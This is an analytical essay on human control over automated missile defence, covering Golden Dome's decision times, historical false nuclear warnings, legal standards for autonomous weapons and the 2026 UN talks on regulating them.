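Adding satellites can create time for a human decision, because an interceptor that starts closer to the missile can launch later. In the invented example, reserving 30 seconds for the decision cuts the interceptor's flight time against the slower-burning missile from 200 seconds to 170, so the defence needs 38 percent more interceptors. Against the faster-burning missile, the flight time falls from 100 seconds to 70, and the number of interceptors needed roughly doubles.

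The American Physical Society's figures follow a similar pattern. Allowing 30 seconds to decide would require 100 more interceptors against one liquid-fuelled missile, 2,000 more against one solid-fuelled missile, and 20,000 more against ten solid-fuelled missiles.

The study's estimates imply that each interceptor in orbit would cost about $20 million to $32 million. At that price, allowing 30 seconds to decide how to respond to ten liquid-fuelled missiles would cost $30 billion to $50 billion, or at least $1 billion a second. The estimates are based on prices from 2012, and according to the study, cheaper launches could reduce them by a factor of ten or more.

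In 30 seconds, a trained officer might recognise a familiar pattern or check a list of announced space launches, but there would hardly be time to reach the president and explain what was happening. If ten missiles were launched together, the same 30 seconds would have to cover all of them.

The officer would sometimes have longer. If an interceptor happened to be 200 kilometres from the meeting point instead of 400, its flight would take 50 seconds instead of 100, leaving 50 seconds to decide. The software could calculate and display that deadline, but planners could not count on an interceptor being that close.

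### Who moves the setting

In a speech on 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that control of the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" during peacetime and become steadily more automated as a threat accelerated.

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that Golden Dome's command system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). An executive at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One (2025) that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut the number needed for fire control from a dozen to two.

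Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in a fast attack. They object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone and which it must refuse. They also ask what happens if a track could be either a launch or debris, or if an enemy learns what moves the slider.

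An attacker could exploit that last possibility if it knew what would switch the system to automatic. If the trigger were a burst of launches, it could fire cheap decoy rockets to make the system waste the few interceptors in reach. It could also avoid the signs the defenders were watching for and attack while every shot still needed approval.

Requiring a person to approve every shot in peacetime would therefore leave gaps against a surprise attack unless the Pentagon bought extra satellites. If it bought only enough interceptors for automatic firing, and an officer took 30 seconds to approve a shot at the faster-burning missile in the example, each interceptor could cover only half the intended area, and there might be none in reach. The first stage of Golden Dome is meant to stop a surprise attack on the leaders who might have to give permission, but it will depend mainly on existing interceptors,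 which allow more time.

Gopalaswamy and Dant want rules written and rehearsed long before they are needed. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can sound sirens automatically within seconds of a radar detection because it worked out the rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is a better guide to rehearsal than to risk, because a false interceptor launch could destroy another country's rocket, while a false siren only sends people to shelters unnecessarily.

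Gopalaswamy and Dant also say that none of the contracts awarded so far covers the rule for deciding when to fire, a model to rehearse it or a test to prove it. That may be too sweeping, given the nine-company group and the two software tests. But a test can show that an order travels correctly from a sensor to an interceptor without showing that the system was right to send it. They propose that a company that doesn't favour any supplier's equipment should connect everything, and note that contractors are already waiting for such work.

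Evidence that automatic firing is safe would be hard to collect. Suppose the software ran in the background, unable to fire, while 300 rockets a year carried satellites into space. Three years without mistaking any of them for an attack would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that its error rate was below about 1 in 300. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 launches without a mistake, or a century at that pace. Simulated launches could provide some of the missing evidence, but only about errors their designers had thought of.

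### When the rocket is not an attack

A rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a long-range missile in its first minute. With 300 launches a year and software that mistook one in 10,000 for an attack, always allowing automatic firing would create a 45 percent chance of at least one mistaken shot over 20 years. Allowing it for only ten days a year would reduce the chance to less than 2 percent, which is a good argument for Guetlein's adjustable control. But those ten days would probably fall during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

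Even a correct decision to fire could alarm another nuclear power. The American Physical Society says that interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would often have to hit it over China, and that those that missed would come down in China or Russia. The defence might fire dozens of interceptors. Orbiting interceptors could also attack satellites, including those in high orbits. A Russian or Chinese officer who detected them firing might have only minutes to judge whether they were aimed at a North Korean missile or at the satellites that warn of an American attack.

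A successful interception may also stop the missile's engines without destroying the warhead, which could then fall short and explode in China, Russia, Canada or the United States. The American Physical Society notes that this would happen during a nuclear war and probably over a thinly populated area, which makes it less serious than the explosion the defence had prevented. But the government of the country where the warhead exploded might not know what had happened, and would have to work out who had attacked it.

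### False warnings that people had time to question

In November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings, with missile counts that kept changing, and the sensors again detected no missiles.

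In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly detected five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the warning. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a real rocket, launched from Norway with scientific instruments on board. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

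People had minutes to make these checks. A boost-phase defence set to fire automatically would have had to act within about a minute, before most of the checks were complete. An interceptor launched at the missiles falsely reported in 1979 would have had nothing to hit, although other countries could have detected its launch. In 1995, an interceptor could have destroyed a real rocket.

Petrov's reasoning would also be less useful for Golden Dome. He doubted the warning because five missiles were too few for a real attack, but Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea.

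The stakes were also higher in those years, because a government might have answered a false warning with nuclear weapons. Firing an interceptor by mistake does much less direct harm, but it may start a crisis that leads to a mistaken nuclear retaliation.

### Does a defence give leaders more time?

With a defence, a president warned of one incoming missile could let the interceptors try first and wait for the result, rather than having to decide how to respond before knowing whether the missile is real. If the warning were false, the president would find out when no missile arrived. The Atlantic Council makes a related argument, that a shield should help guarantee America's ability to retaliate after an attack. A government sure its forces will survive has less reason to use them early.

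How much this helps depends on the size of the attack. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of success, misses are independent, and the defenders fire four at every missile. They would stop a single missile 94 percent of the time, but would stop every missile in a group of ten only 52 percent of the time. A president might be willing to wait if one missile were coming, but not if ten were. The existing American interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, and the American Physical Society expects them to do worse in a real attack, because the tests were scripted and did not include realistic decoys.

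These interceptors work during the coasting phase, so they could give a president more time to decide whether to retaliate without forcing an officer to approve a shot within seconds. Orbiting boost-phase interceptors might also protect that time, but only if somebody had already accepted having little or no time to decide whether to intercept.

Missile defence could leave an adversary less time to decide whether to launch. Russian or Chinese leaders may fear that the United States could strike first, destroy most of their missiles and use the shield to stop the rest. They would then have reason to launch as soon as they received a warning, before their missiles were lost, which would leave their officers less time to question a false alarm. They could also build more missiles. The American Physical Society thinks American defences are already encouraging China to do so, and estimates that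 an attacker could add one missile for about a thousandth of what it would cost to counter it from orbit. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* calls the shield destabilising for similar reasons.

Supporters reply that China and Russia are expanding or modernising their forces anyway, and that doubt about whether an attack would succeed should discourage them from trying one. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on what the Pentagon builds. A few dozen interceptors in Alaska can't stop hundreds of Russian missiles, so they give Moscow little reason to launch early. Thousands of interceptors in orbit would give it more reason, especially if it didn't know when they were set to fire automatically.

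## Where human judgement can still be exercised

People decide in advance when the system may fire, even if no one has time to consider each shot. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether such decisions amount to "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with making the phrase central to the debate.

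### Three accounts of control

The most demanding view of human control is that a person must approve each shot. Article 36 came close to this when it argued that international law should require meaningful human control over "individual attacks". The US Air Force applied a strict version in 2003, when it barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission.

However, one attack can include several targets. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of a UN expert group on autonomous weapons said in September 2026 that, under the group's definition, people who pick out a particular formation to attack have chosen the targets, but if they only set a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system is choosing. An operator who approves firing at twelve drones on the screen has therefore chosen the targets, but one who tells the system to fire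 at "anything low and fast" has not.

A less demanding standard lets the system fire by itself as long as a person can stop it. US policy relies on such supervision for many local defences. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also wants a person to be able to intervene effectively, but only as one safeguard among several. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it observes that almost all autonomous weapons in use today have an operator who can intervene.

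The third account relies on rules fixed in advance, which limit what the system may fire at, where, for how long and under what conditions. Türkiye told the UN group that control need not be constant or direct, and that it understood the group's text to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person had authorised earlier. The legal scholar Agata Kleczkowska argues in *Autonomous weapons and the right to self-defence* that the legality of an autonomous defence generally depends on how people programmed it and whether they activated it in the right circumstances. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch proposal for going too far in this direction. They consider it deeply problematic to leave a weapon without human restraint after deployment, especially among civilians.

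A defence can combine advance limits, a veto and human approval of individual shots. The ICRC wants both advance limits and a veto. A crew can also approve doubtful shots while the system handles the clear ones. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia telling a meeting that human control matters, but that each state should choose its form.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots adds in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can't control a weapon unless they understand how it works. This applies to every account of human control. The officer who ordered Patriot's launchers to "ready" in April 2003 made a decision, but he didn't know it would make the system fire.

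### From seconds to months

People can exercise judgement during a single shot, over the course of an attack, when a commander changes the alert level, and when designers and officials write the rules.

| Time available | Approval of each shot | Supervision with a veto | Rules fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shot: seconds | Possible against one slow missile, but hardly against a fast one | Stops only the mistakes an operator notices in time | Nobody needs to act |
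| An attack: minutes | Operators can divide the tracks or approve groups | Operators can stop firing after a first mistake | A commander can narrow or widen the limits |
| A change of alert: hours | Commanders can add operators and send them flight plans | Commanders can choose which tracks operators watch most closely | Commanders can set the area and an expiry time |
| Design and rule-writing: months | Designers can choose what evidence appears with each request | Testers can measure how many tracks one person can supervise | Lawyers, pilots and air traffic controllers can challenge the rules |

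When people have only a few seconds to decide, their approval or veto may come too late. Rules set in advance avoid this delay, but any mistake in them takes effect immediately.

Over several minutes, people can learn from what has happened. If the first twenty drones all come from the east, a commander can restrict automatic fire to that direction, so the system no longer threatens friendly aircraft returning from the west. After a mistaken launch, a quick order to stop firing can protect the next aircraft.

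Some of the shootdowns described earlier would have been easiest to prevent hours or years beforehand. Iran could have closed its airspace before Flight 752 took off, and the carrier could have sent its fighters' return plan to the Gettysburg. Patriot's developers had years to narrow the criteria that led the system to classify a Tornado as a missile.

These earlier opportunities don't make the final seconds unimportant. On the Vincennes, a glance at a display could have caught the mistake.

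### What the law of armed conflict requires

The main rules on attacks are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. It defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules also apply to defensive weapons. The United States and Türkiye are among the countries that have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC considers the rules described below to be customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined.

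Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, from those that become military through use, such as a bus carrying troops, which may be civilian again an hour later. A missile stays a military objective until it is destroyed, so the difficulty in air defence is knowing whether the track is a missile.

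The ICRC says that activating an autonomous weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By the same reasoning, a commander could break the law by switching on automatic fire near a busy airway if the software's criteria for a missile were so broad that an airliner could meet them. The rule protects friendly pilots less because it governs violence against the adversary, so a defence could comply with it and still be unacceptably dangerous to its own side.

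The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For an interception, much of that harm comes from falling wreckage. The rule fits air defence awkwardly, because the main benefit of an interception is often saving civilians, which is not obviously a military advantage.

Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, reduce harm to civilians and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the requirement depends on the time available. A crew with only seconds left can't telephone air traffic control, but officials could have installed a direct line months earlier.

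The ICRC says that if a weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the user to choose another feasible method that allows intervention and reduces civilian harm. Automatic fire is therefore easier to justify against a missile that leaves only seconds to respond than against a single slow drone.

The ICRC also argues that an autonomous attack begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. In its view, that person must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. This is manageable for a ship's gun active for ten minutes in open sea, but much harder for a network that covers a region for a week.

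### Is defence a special case?

Missiles and most attack drones carry no people, so destroying them kills nobody directly. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that milder forms of human control may therefore be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons aimed only at objects.

Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, quotes the US delegation's statement to the UN that states have used autonomous functions in weapons for decades, and gives Phalanx on British ships as an example. This record shows that navies find these systems useful and acceptable, but most of it comes from short-range weapons on ships and bases, so it is weak evidence that the same would hold for a network over a crowded region.

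The UN expert group's definition has no exception for defensive systems. The group's chair said that the definition is based on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A Patriot battery that can select and engage targets by itself would presumably count as autonomous, even if its crew always approved the shots.

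The argument for an exception is weaker when crewed aircraft are flying in the same area. The Tornado's crew died because Patriot classified their aircraft as a missile, so a rule to fire only at missiles would not have saved them. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would not solve this either, because that category includes crewed fighter jets and warships.

Occasionally the threat carries innocent people. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner being used as a weapon. A system that minimised expected loss by counting lives would make the trade-off the court rejected.

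Falling debris is a problem even when the label is correct. Suppose that wreckage from a drone intercepted over a suburb kills an average of 0.1 people, and that an armed drone would kill two if it got through. Intercepting an armed drone is clearly worthwhile, but intercepting an unarmed decoy heading for an empty field does more harm than letting it through. If the defenders can't tell the two apart, firing saves lives on average only if more than one drone in twenty is armed. Whoever sets the rule for firing must therefore estimate what proportion of drones are armed, and update that estimate if the enemy starts sending more decoys.

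The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state's duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) suggests this duty may be relevant to debris from interceptions. A government therefore still has obligations to people beneath an interception, even though an enemy started the attack.

Defensive networks can also direct attacks. A radar that tracks a missile can trace its path back to the launcher, and destroying the launcher may stop the next missile. But the launcher has a crew and may be parked near homes. If the track's velocity is wrong by 5 metres a second, projecting it back 60 seconds gives a launch point about 300 metres off. The launcher may also drive away. At 10 metres a second, it would be 3 kilometres from the launch point after five minutes, and an unrelated lorry might be parked where it had been.

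An automatic order to fire an interceptor should not also authorise an attack on the launcher, which needs its own decision based on a current view of the site. The two decisions can be hard to separate because the same software may send the same tracking data to interceptors and to the weapons that would strike the launcher. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* considers an even closer link between defence and attack, in which a defender turns an incoming missile back towards the enemy, and concludes that this would itself be an attack.

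The case for exempting defensive systems from limits on autonomous weapons is most convincing at sea, when no crewed aircraft are nearby and nobody is below to be hit by wreckage. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to places where civilians and civilian objects are not present. Taken literally, that would permit Phalanx in open water but forbid automatic fire over a city, where people may need it most. The proposal doesn't explain how to defend a city against missiles that leave no time for human approval.

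### Are advance rules a form of deliberation?

One argument for writing the rules in advance is that it moves human judgement to a time when people can exercise it properly. A person with seven seconds to approve a shot can hardly deliberate, but officials who write the rules months earlier can consult pilots, look at accident reports and argue about how much protection a hospital should get.

The objection to relying on judgements made in advance is that people cannot foresee every case that will matter. The ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because circumstances change and people have a continuing duty to cancel an unlawful attack. The officials who wrote Patriot's criteria were not thinking of a particular Tornado returning to Kuwait, and probably no one wrote a rule for a launcher whose bearings were wrong by 107 degrees.

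But the ICRC's standard covers only reasonably foreseeable changes. A silent transponder was foreseeable in 2003, since IFF had already performed badly in exercises. Designers usually can't predict the details of an accident, but they can often anticipate the type of failure and decide what the system should do when it happens.

Narrow limits on automatic fire reduce the number of cases commanders have to anticipate. *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Suppose 200 friendly flights a day cross a defended area, and the software would wrongly fire at one in a thousand. Leaving it on automatic all day would cause a mistaken shot about every five days. If commanders allowed automatic fire for only two hours a day in a tenth of the area, and flights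 were evenly spread, the average would fall to one every 600 days.

Flights are rarely spread so evenly. An air strike may provoke a missile attack just as the strike aircraft are coming home, as happened to the Gettysburg's carrier group. If 20 aircraft returned through the automatic zone during those two hours, there would be a mistaken shot every 50 days on average. Commanders could exclude the return route from automatic fire, but an enemy who discovered the gap could send missiles through it.

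A cap on engagements limits the damage from an error that affects many tracks. If a misaligned radar mislabelled ten aircraft and the system had to stop after four engagements, at least six would escape. The cap would also stop the system during a thirty-drone raid unless an officer renewed its permission.

Permission for automatic fire can also be set to expire, so that the system returns to holding fire unless an officer renews it. Without a time limit, an officer who switches on automatic fire for a raid and forgets to switch it off might leave it on for the rest of a six-hour watch. With a 20-minute limit, it would switch off after 20 minutes. A display should warn the crew before permission expires, because holding fire is dangerous if missiles are still arriving. The limit adds little protection if the officer renews permission without checking the air picture.

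Rehearsal can reveal some of the cases that the rule-writers missed. Testers could run a month of recorded flights through the software with the launchers disconnected. At 200 flights a day, software that misread one flight in 1,000 would produce about six false alarms. If it misread only one in 100,000, there would be a 94 percent chance that the test produced none. Testers could also delete some IFF replies or rotate a radar's bearings to see what the rule does when equipment fails.

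The December draft would also forbid systems from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Otherwise, the software might behave differently in combat than it did when crews rehearsed with it. The ICRC wants a new legal review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets.

After an incident, investigators need a record of who approved the rule, who activated it, what they knew and what the software did. Stop Killer Robots argues that nobody can be properly accountable without meaningful human control. A record can't create that control, but it can show whether a person examined the evidence before pressing the button. Regular reviews should also cover attacks that ended without incident, since a rule may have nearly caused the system to shoot down an airliner without anyone noticing.

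These measures make advance rules much better than an unrestricted automatic mode. They don't fully answer the objection, because a novel case can still arise inside the limits. A veto helps if an operator has time to notice such a case. When the window is only a few seconds, the commander who activates the system has to accept some risk that it will make a mistake nobody can stop.

### Does an opponent's speed force full automation?

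An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that a side that keeps a person at the decision step can't keep up with one that lets machines complete the whole cycle. If so, human review can be both a safeguard and a disadvantage. The article limits its argument to certain fast-moving decisions and takes most of its evidence from cyber security. There, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026.

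Faster enemy decisions don't reduce the time defenders have to respond to an existing missile, because they don't make it fly faster. The fast cruise missile in the earlier examples leaves 6.7 seconds whether an officer spent a week planning the launch or software ordered it instantly.

Faster decisions by the attackers matter more once an attack is under way. Suppose their software can redirect a group of drones every 2 seconds, while a defending officer needs 10 seconds to approve each new interceptor assignment. The attackers could change their plan five times before the defenders responded once. The defenders would need software to reassign their interceptors, but the officer could still decide at the start that all the drones in that group were hostile.

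Not every large attack requires automatic permission to fire, either. As calculated earlier, extra operators can allow more time to judge each drone in a group, and a forward radar can lengthen the window for a fast missile. Sometimes, then, there is no time for a person to decide because a government has chosen not to pay for more operators or better sensors. But when a missile appears suddenly at close range, a lack of time may be unavoidable.

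According to the article, if human reviewers repeat all the software's work, they lose the time it saved, but if they don't, there seems little point in having them. A reviewer can avoid both problems by checking something the software doesn't know, such as whether the carrier is still waiting for any aircraft. The article accepts that people still catch some obvious errors that AI misses, though fewer than before.

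### The 2026 UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention's expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

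The final text is weaker than earlier drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), countries including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In air defence, those terms cover much of the work people can do in the months before an attack. The ICRC had called the requirements for testing and predictability essential to meaningful control.

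Before that session, the ICRC had also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for other targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists missiles first among its examples of such objects and notes that earlier drafts had included this limit. The ICRC told Al-Monitor (2026) that it was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons. Its dispute with the military powers is therefore more about the limits on such weapons, and whether those limits should be binding, than about whether a ship may automatically shoot down a missile.

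The convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November, had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference president said some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

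The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one. In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported such a mandate.

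Nakamitsu urged countries to begin work immediately, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The new mandate doesn't change the law that applies to air defences today. The convention works by consensus, so any one party can still block a treaty in 2028.
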